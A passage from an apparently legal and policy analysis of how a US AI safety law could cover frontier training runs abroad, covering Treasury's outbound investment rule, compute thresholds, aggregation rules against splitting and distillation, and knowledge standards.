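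The argument about nationality, as reported, is weaker. A company incorporated in the Cayman Islands can still meet the nationality test through its management or owners, and the location of its servers is not part of the test. Without knowing Butterfly Effect's shareholdings and the facts about its management, outsiders cannot tell whether it met the test.

Treasury does not appear to have announced how the inquiry ended. The Amidi penalty of July 2026 was the programme's first, so Benchmark had not been penalised before then. Fortune (2026) suggests that American scrutiny may have been one reason Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore after the funding round. The later move could not have changed the legal position, because whether the rule covers an investment depends on the facts on the day it is completed.

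The question of Manus's nationality arose again, this time on the Chinese side, after Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion in a deal announced in December 2025. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the foreign acquisition and required the parties to withdraw (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). According to Chan's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus AI deal over tech transfer concerns*, Manus was by then incorporated in Singapore, its staff had moved into Meta's offices there and its earlier investors had received their money. Manus has since begun to separate from Meta and intends to delete some customer data (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*).

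A safety law can avoid much of this dispute because it would depend on whether a US person or its subsidiary trained a model, not on whether Butterfly Effect was Chinese. It would also have to apply earlier than either government acted. Meta and Manus can at least try to undo a merger, but once a developer has trained a model, any copy of the weights preserves the result. The trigger should therefore come before training, when the developer can still change its plans.

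### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

A trigger based on training has a precedent outside investment law. In September 2024 the Commerce Department published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, a proposed rule that relied on the government's power to survey the defence industrial base. US persons would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations that they conducted or planned to conduct within six months. They would also have had to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a very large computing cluster.

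The proposal set a quarterly reporting schedule. After a company notified Commerce of such an activity, the department would send it questions about the planned training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer. In each of the seven quarters after its report, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that.

The proposal covered only some training runs abroad. Its definition of a US person was close to Treasury's and included the foreign branches of American companies. The trigger did not require the training to take place in the United States, so the Delaware corporation would have had to report a run it carried out itself in the Gulf. But the proposal had no counterpart to Treasury's provisions on controlled foreign entities, so a run by the Gulf subsidiary could have gone unreported unless the parent was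 also conducting it.

Commerce had not adopted the proposal by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, and no final rule appears to have followed.

The words "conducts or plans" are worth keeping because they make the duty apply early enough to influence the run. But a safety law should count its deadlines from the planned start of the run instead of using the quarterly calendar, under which fourth-quarter reports were due on 15 January and first-quarter reports on 15 April. Under that calendar, if a developer decided on 20 January to start a 90-day run on 1 February, its next report would not be due until day 74.

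The cluster trigger is harder to judge. A cluster is easier to see than a training run because it needs buildings, power lines and large orders of chips, and it exists before the run starts. But in the Gulf case, the cluster belongs to a local operator that is not a US person. Operators can also use a cluster only to run existing models for customers, without training anything. A large lease works better as evidence that someone is planning a run than as the event that creates a duty to write a safety case.

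### A definition of a covered training run

The pieces can now be put together. A safety law could define its trigger as follows:

1. A covered training run is the use of computation to set or adjust the weights of an AI model, if the total computation behind the model exceeds the threshold and any part of the run takes place outside the United States.
2. A developer conducts the run if it decides that the run will take place and either carries it out or has another person do so.
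3. The run starts with the first training operation under a plan that the developer expects to exceed the threshold. If there was no such plan, it starts when the total passes the threshold.
4. The total includes the computation used to train any earlier model whose weights the developer builds on, and the computation used to generate outputs on which the model then trains.
5. Further training of an existing model is a new covered training run only if the computation added since the last safety case, or since another developer supplied the weights, exceeds a set share of the earlier total.

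The words "any part" in the first paragraph deal with split runs. A developer can train a model in Texas for two months and finish it in the Gulf, or use both sites at once. If the law counted only the operations done abroad, the developer could divide the work so that the foreign part stayed below the threshold. Counting the whole run removes the incentive to do this. The law would then also need a matching duty for runs entirely within the United States. Without one, developers would have a reason unrelated to safety to avoid foreign sites.

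A start date tied to the developer's plan excludes the many small experiments that precede a large run, provided that the developer discards their weights. A run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy is still the same run. Some developers average the weights of several models to make a new one, and the computation used to train all of them should then count.

The fourth paragraph matters most for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training on a fragment of text takes roughly three times as many operations as generating one, because the software has to work backwards through the model to compute the adjustments. If a developer generates ten fragments for every one it trains on, generation takes 10 units of computation and training takes 3. A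 law that covered only the adjustments would count 3 of the 13 units, or 23 per cent of the computation.

The fifth paragraph replaces Treasury's carve-out for internal use. A start-up that adapts a large published model with a little extra training would have no duty, whether it sold the result or kept it for its own use. A developer that added a large amount of training would need a new safety case, even if it did the training in small stages, because the stages would be counted together. The European Commission took a similar approach in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which set the threshold for treating a modifier as a provider at one third of the original computation. That may be too high here. If the Delaware corporation trained a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations and its Gulf subsidiary added 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the addition would be only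 a quarter of the original computation, yet it could change what the model can do.

The Manus case illustrates a limit of a trigger based on training. Semafor observed in 2025 that recent gains in AI had come less from training than from running models repeatedly until they reached a good answer, and that Manus might advance the field this way. The definition counts reinforcement learning, which is part of what makes models good at such reasoning, but it would miss gains that come from giving a model better tools or more time on each task without changing its weights. A law could address this by requiring developers to update the safety case when they make such changes to a model that is already covered. Making every new tool a separate trigger would make the rule too broad again, like Treasury's "AI system".

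### Whether to keep a country list

The 2024 rule needs a list of countries because its purpose is to hold back particular rivals. Using the same narrow list in a safety law would provoke fewer objections from allied governments, but it would leave out the Gulf run and any run in Canada, Norway or Japan. The hazard of a badly tested model does not depend on where the chips are, and a developer could avoid the duty by training in a country that is not on the list.

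Lists also go out of date. Sheppard's *Treasury Proposes Expansion Of The Outbound Investment Program* (2026) reports that both the COINS Act and the 2026 proposal name Venezuela under the Maduro regime, although the proposal notes that this regime no longer exists and that the United States recognised a new head of state in March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the countries added alongside China are already subject to separate sanctions, so China remains the programme's main focus in practice.

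A better argument for treating some countries differently is that a government that can compel companies to hand over technology might seize the weights of a model trained on its territory. That risk affects which security measures a safety case should require for the site, but it does not justify exempting runs elsewhere. The trigger should therefore contain no country list, and it should not authorise any run that the outbound rule or export controls forbid.

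A list could still be useful for recognising foreign safety laws, along the lines of Treasury's exception for third countries with their own measures. If another government already required an equivalent safety case, the developer could file the same document in the United States. The run would still be covered, and the American regulator would still learn of it. Removing such runs from the definition would make the American law depend on how well the other government enforced its own.

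### Handing weights or data to a foreign partner

Suppose the Delaware corporation finishes a model in Texas and sends the weights to an independent company in Abu Dhabi that has no American owners or managers. The Abu Dhabi company then trains the model further on a large scale. Licensing the weights would not be a covered transaction under the 2024 rule, since it gives the American company no equity, and the Abu Dhabi company is not Chinese in any case. Under the definition above, whether the duty applies depends on who decides on the further training.

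| What the US developer provides | Its role in the partner's run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, data or code | Sets the training plan, or pays for the run and receives the new weights | Covered training run of the US developer |
| Unpublished weights | None | No covered training run, but a duty to report the transfer |
| Data or code only | None | No duty |
| Weights already published | None | No duty |

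In the top row, the American company has someone else carry out its run, so the contract does not relieve it of the duty. A regulator could look at who chose the data, who paid for the chips and who received the finished model. The label on the agreement should not matter, because the parties could call the same arrangement a licence, a research partnership or a service contract.

The second row, a duty to report, is a compromise. The American company cannot write a safety case for a run it doesn't control, and it may not know what data the partner will use. But its weights could save the partner most of the cost of building such a model, so the regulator has good reason to know where they went. In January 2025 Commerce published a stricter rule, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the largest models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced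 that it would rescind the rule. A duty to report would interfere less with research partnerships than a licence requirement. The law could limit the duty to models above the threshold and to transfers that allow the recipient to continue training.

Data are harder to treat this way, because a partner that receives only data must supply its own computation, and the transfer itself has no count of operations. The most valuable data may be answers written by the American company's own model, which a partner can use to train a new model to imitate it. A law triggered by every such transfer would cover many ordinary sales of access to AI models, since any customer can save the answers it receives. It is safer to leave data out unless the American company also has a role in the training run, and to accept that some partners will train on answers from American models without any US person owing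 a duty for the result.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no particular partner to report, because anyone in the world can download them and continue the training. The developer therefore has to address that further training before publication, in the safety case for the original model.

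## Setting the compute thresholds

The drafter still has to choose the compute threshold used to define a covered training run. The 2024 rule has three compute thresholds for AI, along with tests based on the system's intended use.

| Tier | Computation used in training | Design or intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (section 850.224) | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 using primarily biological sequence data | Designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the developer for such use |
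| Notifiable (section 850.217), if not already prohibited | More than 10^23 operations | Designed for one of those uses, or intended for cybersecurity applications, digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools or the control of robotic systems |

A row applies if a system meets any one of its tests. A small program for aiming artillery puts its developer in the prohibited tier however little training it took. So does a translation model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, because that much compute is enough whatever the model's purpose.

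In its July 2024 draft rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury asked for comments on several possible thresholds, measured in computational operations: 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 for the general prohibition, 10^23 or 10^24 for biological models, and 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 for notification. The 10^26 option would have matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

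The order behind the investment rule told the U.S. Department of the Treasury to require notification of investments in technologies that "may contribute" to the national security threat and to prohibit investments in those that pose a "particularly acute" one. Neither phrase implies a number. Treasury also wanted to limit unintended consequences without leaving loopholes. Consistent with both aims, it chose the lowest candidate threshold for notification, which lets it learn of many deals, and the middle one for the general prohibition.

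A safety law should leave the rule's use tests out of its trigger. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer's intentions can change after training. The tests can also be vague. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) points out, for example, that the rule never defined the control of robotic systems.

The biological test is more useful, because a regulator can check it against the training data. Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than leading language models. Two of the largest, ESM3 (2024) and Evo 2 (2025), took about 1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations to train, according to their developers. But the rule does not define "primarily", so a developer might avoid the lower threshold by mixing enough ordinary text into the training data. A safety law could instead count the operations spent on biological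 sequences, whatever else the model learned from.

### Two ways to count operations

An engineer can estimate the size of a run from the model or from the chips. The first method uses the formula

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces into which software divides text. During training, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token. Working backwards to compute the adjustments to the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

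The notification threshold of 10^23 operations falls between two of the Llama 2 models that Meta published in July 2023. Meta trained each model on 2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model took 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and the 13-billion-parameter model took about 1.6 × 10^23.

The second method, which starts from the chips, gave about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Gulf run (3.1 × 10^26 with less rounding). It assumed that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation. This is realistic, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model. The first method gives the same total if the Gulf model has, for example, 1 trillion parameters and trains on 52 trillion tokens.

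The chip method also gives the approximate cost of a training run that reaches a given threshold. The table assumes the same chips and utilisation, and a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

| Operations | Chip-hours | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $170,000 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.7 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $17 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $170 million |
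| Gulf run, 3.1 × 10^26 | 216 million | $540 million |

A university department could afford a training run at Treasury's notification threshold, but only a large company or a very well-funded start-up could afford one at 10^26 operations.

The two methods are most useful together, because each exposes errors in the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, with only 37 billion active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used about 2.8 million chip-hours. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the active parameters are counted, which is in Treasury's notifiable tier, and 6 × 10^25 if all of them are, which is in the prohibited tier. The chip-hours show that the lower figure is right, because to perform 6 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about three times its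 peak speed, even in 8-bit arithmetic, the fastest format DeepSeek used.

A safety law should specify active parameters and require both estimates. If they differ by more than, say, 30 per cent, the developer should have to explain why. One innocent reason is that some developers save memory by computing intermediate results twice, which raises the true figure from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The law should exclude this repeated work from the count, since it adds nothing to what the model learns.

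Reinforcement learning needs another term for the text that the model generates, at about two operations per active parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens trained on + 2 × parameters × tokens generated.

### The thresholds and today's largest models

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2 × 10^25 operations. By June 2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. It estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released the following month, took about 5 × 10^26, and xAI indicated that roughly half of this went to reinforcement learning.

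Epoch AI also found that the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 would take around 3 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 operations. This estimate extrapolates from 2025, and developers no longer publish the figures that would confirm it. But it suggests that the Gulf run would be large but not exceptional, and that the largest runs would use several hundred times as much computation as Treasury's prohibition threshold.

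### Treasury's reasons for dropping the thresholds

The 2026 proposal would prohibit covered AI investments outright, removing the notification tier for AI, the compute thresholds and the use tests. Treasury argues that no one metric or cut-off can yet separate advanced models from the rest, and that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate" (Holland & Knight, *No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). It adds that developers now improve their models in other ways, such as with new post-training techniques and synthetic data (training material generated by a model) (National Law Review, *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*).

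Congress did not require this change. The COINS Act allows Treasury to set technical parameters for both tiers, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Treasury has also asked for comments on alternatives that would serve the same goal, so the thresholds could return in the final rule. Rhodium Group is watching whether the Commerce Department takes the same approach to AI export controls.

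Treasury's argument is strong for a rule meant to deny capital to a rival. A Chinese company just below the threshold may be as useful to China's military as one just above it. An American investor also has to get the computation figure from the company seeking investment. If Treasury bans too much, American investors lose some profitable deals, which Treasury may find acceptable.

A safety law still needs a compute threshold, because it has no nationality test to limit which training runs it covers. Less depends on this threshold than on Treasury's, because it only determines which runs are examined, and the safety case then addresses how dangerous the model is. The developer also knows how many chips it used, so it doesn't have to rely on another company's answer.

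Some of Treasury's reasoning still applies. If post-training and synthetic data make models more capable, a compute count that excludes them will miss important training runs. And if no single measure identifies advanced models, nobody should assume a model is safe because it falls below the threshold.

The proposal would also cover improvements that involve no training. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that a company would count as a developer if it extended a third party's model with an "agentic harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Counting training operations cannot detect such a product, so a safety law has to rely on updated safety cases to cover it.

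### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and is hard to reduce without giving something up, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can partly verify it. But they recommend thresholds only as a first filter, not as the sole basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take.

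Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve results by giving a finished model more time on each question. OpenAI's models seem to support her argument. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 was trained with less computation than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released a few months earlier.

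A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, well below a threshold of 10^26.

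Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods also help the developers with the most chips, who will usually discover a dangerous capability first. If the law covers those developers, governments get some warning before smaller ones catch up. This supports a threshold aimed at the largest runs, but only if someone acts on the warning, because a large developer's safety case from 2026 will not restrain a small laboratory that reproduces the same capability in 2029.

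Hooker's objection therefore weakens the case for a fixed threshold more than the case for counting compute. She suggests thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines several measures. None of the alternatives to counting compute works as well on its own for a duty that has to start before training.

### Other possible triggers

**Spending.** A California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A cost test protects small developers and is easy to explain. But prices for the same work vary between countries, and a foreign government can subsidise them. If a Gulf state fund offered the chips at 40 cents an hour each, the Gulf run would cost about $86 million and fall below a $100 million threshold, even though it would produce the same model.

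**The developer's size.** California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is a poor guide for a safety law, since a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest using a company's spending on AI research and development instead. This test would cover the new laboratory and be harder to avoid by splitting up a training run, but it could also cover every minor model a large company trains.

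**Capability tests.** Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the hazard, but the results arrive after much or all of the training and can be very imprecise. METR, a research organisation, measures how long programming tasks take a human and finds the longest ones that a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. A regulator could not have told from this result whether the model met a legal threshold of 24 hours.

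In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, and a lower score is better. On OpenAI's main test data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Strong new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared after it fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

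If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent on geometric average, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent. Unlike most capability tests, this measure is available throughout training, so a law could require a developer to pause at a certain score. It would also reflect improvements in training methods, which a count of operations cannot do.

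Perplexity is not yet suitable as a statutory threshold. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and other developers use different data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy. A regulator would need a common test set and would have to keep it secret, because a developer could lower its score by training on it. Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. The measure therefore misses much of what reinforcement learning adds.

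| Trigger | Can the developer apply it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes, from the plan | Better methods need fewer operations |
| Training cost | Yes, roughly | Prices differ and subsidies distort them |
| Revenue | Yes | Misses new, well-funded laboratories |
| Research spending | Yes | Covers minor models of large companies |
| Capability tests | No | Late and often imprecise |
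| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | No common test, and misses gains in reasoning |

### A starting number and a way to change it

The full duty should apply to training runs that use more than 10^26 operations in total, or more than 10^24 on biological sequences. The general threshold matches SB 53's, so a developer that trains in both California and the Gulf would need only one count. It is high enough to exclude universities and most start-ups, while the Gulf run is three times the threshold. Developers could be required to file only a short report for runs above a lower threshold of 10^25, which would show the regulator how many runs fall just below the main threshold.

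The law also needs a way to cover dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but lets the European Commission designate models below that level too. An American regulator could have a similar power, based on capability tests. Such a designation would come after training, so it could govern the model's release and further training but not the original run.

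Any fixed threshold will become outdated, mainly because of two trends. The regulator may want to raise it as leading developers use more computation and more models pass it, but may also want to lower it as better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

The first trend could quickly add to a regulator's work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It also examines a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In the median forecast, that threshold would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year.

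A relative threshold keeps the workload steady, but it suits a safety law poorly. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run in the world, which the developer may keep secret. If a Chinese company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the Gulf run would no longer be covered, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

A better approach would be to start with a fixed number and tie changes to evidence. The regulator would review the threshold every year. It could raise the number if safety cases for models near the threshold had repeatedly shown nothing of concern, and lower it if tests revealed a dangerous capability in a smaller model. The statute could limit each change to a factor of three and apply it only to runs that start at least six months later, so that no developer becomes covered halfway through a run. SB 53 has a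 weaker version, in which a state department makes annual recommendations but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Splitting, distilling and building on existing models

How well a compute threshold works depends on how the law counts operations. If the law counted each company's operations on each run separately, the Delaware group could have four subsidiaries train the Gulf model in turn, each using about 0.8 × 10^26 operations. Every subsidiary would stay below 10^26, and the last would hold the same model that a single run would have produced.

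The group could also train four models side by side on different data and average their weights. Averaging takes almost no computation, so the combined model would appear to have required almost none. This method usually works less well than one continuous run, but avoiding the duty may be worth the loss in performance.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer has a large model, the teacher, produce answers and trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. When DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers did better than the same model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computation that created the ability went into the teacher, so a count of the student's training compute would miss it.

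Suppose the trillion-parameter Gulf model generates 2 trillion tokens. This takes 2 × 1 trillion × 2 trillion = 4 × 10^24 operations. A student model with 70 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion, which takes another 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Even counting generation, the student's total is about 8 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.

This loophole is limited because the group must first have a teacher, and if the group trained that teacher after the law took effect, it needed a safety case. The loophole remains for teachers that predate the law or that another company trained, and for students released in a different setting from their teachers. For example, a safety case for a teacher that customers can use only through a guarded website provides little evidence that a student is safe if anyone can download its weights.

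New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own training cost more than $5 million. A minimum of this kind is necessary because developers distil many small models for uses such as transcription and autocomplete.

An aggregation clause could spell out the definition's brief rule on what the total includes:

1. The computation behind a model includes all operations used to set or adjust its weights, wherever they take place and whichever companies perform them.
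2. It includes the operations used to train any earlier model whose weights the developer continued, copied or merged into the new one.
3. It includes the operations used to generate or score material on which the model then trained.
4. If the model trained substantially on the outputs of a model that the same group developed or paid for, it also includes the operations used to train that other model. This paragraph applies only if the new model's own training took more than 10^24 operations.
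5. It excludes repeated computation of the same intermediate results, experiments whose weights and outputs the developer discarded, and ordinary use of the finished model by customers.
6. A developer that builds on weights from outside its group owes a new safety case only if it adds more than one tenth of the earlier computation.

The last paragraph fixes the "set share" in the definition of a covered training run at one tenth, and the same share should apply to a developer that adds training after its own last safety case. For a model above 10^26 operations, one tenth is at least 10^25, or about $17 million of computing at the price assumed above, which no start-up would reach by accident. The Gulf subsidiary would exceed the limit if it added reinforcement learning to the Texas model equal to a quarter of the earlier computation.

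The clause changes the result in each of these cases:

| Arrangement | Count for each run alone | Count under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Four subsidiaries train one model in turn | 0.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| The group trains four models and averages them | 0.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| The group distils the Gulf model into a small student | 0.04 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| The group adds 0.3 × 10^26 to a published model of 0.9 × 10^26 | 0.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

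The distilled student model would need a safety case. The law could let the developer rely on the teacher model's safety case if tests showed that the student had no dangerous ability that the teacher lacked, and if the developer released the student behind the same safeguards.

Paragraph 4 deliberately leaves out teacher models from outside the group. An American company that trains a student on answers from an unrelated company's model would count the compute used to generate those answers but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher's training counted, anyone who bought access to a large model and saved its answers might unknowingly cross the threshold. However, the exclusion also lets a developer acquire some of a foreign model's abilities cheaply and without a safety case. The student adds little to the danger if the foreign model's weights are already public, but otherwise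 the regulator would have to rely on its power to designate smaller models.

Covering runs split between unrelated companies requires one more change. The Delaware corporation could train a model in Texas with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, stop, and hand the unpublished weights to an independent Gulf company to finish. The duty to report transfers of weights would not cover this transfer if it began at 10^26, so it should begin at 10^25, the same level as the short report.

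Developers that build on published weights may not know how much computation was used to train them. The files show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, and some publishers disclose neither the tokens nor the chip-hours. The law could let a developer use the publisher's figure, or a reasonable independent estimate if there is none, and require the developer to record the source.

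## Writing the knowledge standard

A developer can count the operations in its own training run from its chip logs, but a parent company, joint-venture partner or data centre owner may not have that figure. A safety law has to specify what each of them must know, or try to find out, before they are liable for a run above the threshold.

The 2024 rule makes knowledge part of the definition of a covered transaction. Suppose an American fund buys shares in a private Chinese company that has trained a language model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The purchase breaks the rule only if the fund knew the relevant facts when it bought the shares. If the fund did not know them, the purchase was not a covered transaction, but the fund must report it if it later gains actual knowledge of them.

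### Three forms of knowledge

Under section 850.216, an investor knows a fact if any one of these is true:

- it has actual knowledge that the fact exists or is substantially certain to occur;
- it is aware of a high probability that the fact exists or will occur;
- it has reason to know that the fact exists.

The fund has actual knowledge if the company's chief executive tells it the size of the run. If he refuses, but the fund has seen invoices for 14 million chip-hours, it is aware of a high probability that the run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, because that is how many the chips assumed for the Gulf run would perform in that time. If the fund never asked, but the company had published the model's size (200 billion parameters) and training data (17 trillion tokens), the fund has reason to know, because those figures give the same total.

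Latham & Watkins' *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* notes that this definition resembles the one in US export controls. According to JD Supra's *New Sheriff in Town*, that test still frustrates exporters, even though they have had years to refine their customer checks.

Most disputes are likely to concern "reason to know", since investors seldom record that they knew a deal was covered. Under section 850.104, Treasury considers the information the investor had and the information it could have had through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". If the investor failed to make such an inquiry, Treasury may find that the investor had reason to know the facts that made the deal a covered transaction. Reason to know counts as knowledge, so the investor is as liable as one who actually knew those facts.

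If an investor makes a proper inquiry and still does not learn the facts, the investor lacks knowledge and the rule does not cover the deal. Export Compliance Daily reported that under the draft rule, Treasury would only "ordinarily" refrain from attributing knowledge to an investor who had made a reasonable inquiry.

### What Treasury considers

Section 850.104(c) lists seven considerations, which apply where relevant and do not exclude others:

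1. the questions the investor put to the target company or another party to the deal, such as a joint-venture partner;
2. the contractual representations or warranties it obtained, or tried to obtain, about whether the rule covers the deal and the target;
3. its efforts to obtain and consider available non-public information;
4. the available public information, its efforts to obtain and consider it, and how well it fits with whatever else the investor had;
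5. whether the investor purposefully avoided learning or seeking relevant information;
6. warning signs, such as evasive answers or a refusal to give information or warranties;
7. its use of available public and commercial databases to identify and verify facts about the target.

Paragraph (d) requires Treasury to judge the inquiry on "the totality of relevant facts and circumstances", so no single item on the list decides the matter. For example, a fund may have done enough without a warranty if it questioned the company's engineers and checked their answers against published papers. Even a signed warranty may not be enough if the fund ignored a newspaper report that contradicted it.

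When it adopted the rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that investors need not read all the public information about a target. They should generally check the target's answers against both free and commercial sources, as they already do when checking for sanctions or corruption risks. They can usually limit their questions to the parties to the deal, but may have to go further where a party's status depends on somebody else, such as its owners.

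### The dispute over a safe harbour

Commenters on the draft wanted more certainty than a list of considerations could give. Several asked for a safe harbour, a promise that Treasury would take no action against an investor who completed specified steps, such as obtaining warranties or using standard questions. Others asked for protection when a target lies or withholds information, at least if the investor relied on its answers in good faith and saw no warning signs.

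They gave practical reasons. Due diligence in China can meet obstacles, and the target alone holds much of the necessary information. Venture capital deals often close quickly, while there may be a lot of public material about a company, in a language the investor does not read. The compute thresholds made this harder because Treasury also counts the computation used for smaller models that a company combines into a larger one, and for any model from which it transfers knowledge. An investor may therefore need figures that the target itself does not have.

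Treasury refused the safe harbour because deals vary too much for a fixed set of steps. It also refused to consider only the information an investor already had, since that could encourage "purposeful blindness". To address false answers, it added the totality test to the final text and suggested that investors who could not verify a fact, and saw no warning signs, might seek a warranty. An investor who is deceived despite a proper inquiry therefore has a good defence, but will not know whether Treasury accepts it until after an investigation.

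The exception for limited partners whose fund has given a binding promise comes close to what the commenters wanted. Treasury could accept a fixed step here because a limited partner often cannot know what the fund will buy.

The investors' complaint about cost is partly justified for small deals. Treasury estimated that each deal would take 50 to 90 hours of diligence, record-keeping and filing, at $221 to $290 an hour. That comes to about $11,000 to $26,000, or 12 to 28 per cent of what Amidi's fund invested in Noematrix. The same complaint would be much weaker against a safety law, because the Gulf run costs $26,000 in computing about every six minutes.

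### Information from the government

The 2026 proposal would largely keep the knowledge standard. Dechert reports that it would add to the list of considerations whether the investor had considered information provided by Treasury, including assessments of particular targets. Dechert also reports that Treasury recognises the limits of diligence in secondary-market deals, where an investor buys from an existing holder, and would again look at all the circumstances.

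Such information could reach investors through confidential feedback on a deal or through anonymised public guidance. Members of the public could also send Treasury evidence about a company. A public database of covered companies is another possibility, but Treasury has no plans to publish one for now (National Law Review (2026)). Investors asked for one in 2024.

An investor who receives an adverse assessment and buys anyway will find it very hard to claim ignorance. The lack of an assessment proves nothing, because Treasury may never have looked at the company. The new consideration therefore helps the government more than it helps investors.

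A similar provision for training abroad would let a regulator share information that a private company cannot get itself. If satellite images and export records suggested that a Gulf data centre held far more chips than its American partner believed, the regulator could send the partner its estimate. The partner would then have to explain the difference or treat the larger figure as correct.

The proposal would also change what investors have to know. Without compute thresholds, an investor would only have to find out whether the target develops any kind of AI system, which is far easier than finding out how many operations were used in training. A safety law that keeps a threshold would still require someone to know the number of operations, but it can place that duty on the people best placed to know.

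### Who might not know about a training run

A developer knows how large its training run is so far, but it can misjudge how large the run will become. The knowledge standard matters more for a parent company monitoring its subsidiary, a partner that shares control of a laboratory, and an American who rents a building or chips to someone else.

A parent has the least excuse for not knowing what its subsidiary does, because it can order the subsidiary to report. A safety law could therefore treat a parent as knowing whatever its majority-owned subsidiary knows. The 2026 proposal's treatment of a controlled foreign entity's knowledge is a step in that direction. A parent that demanded regular counts and received falsified ones should have a defence if it compared them with the chip invoices.

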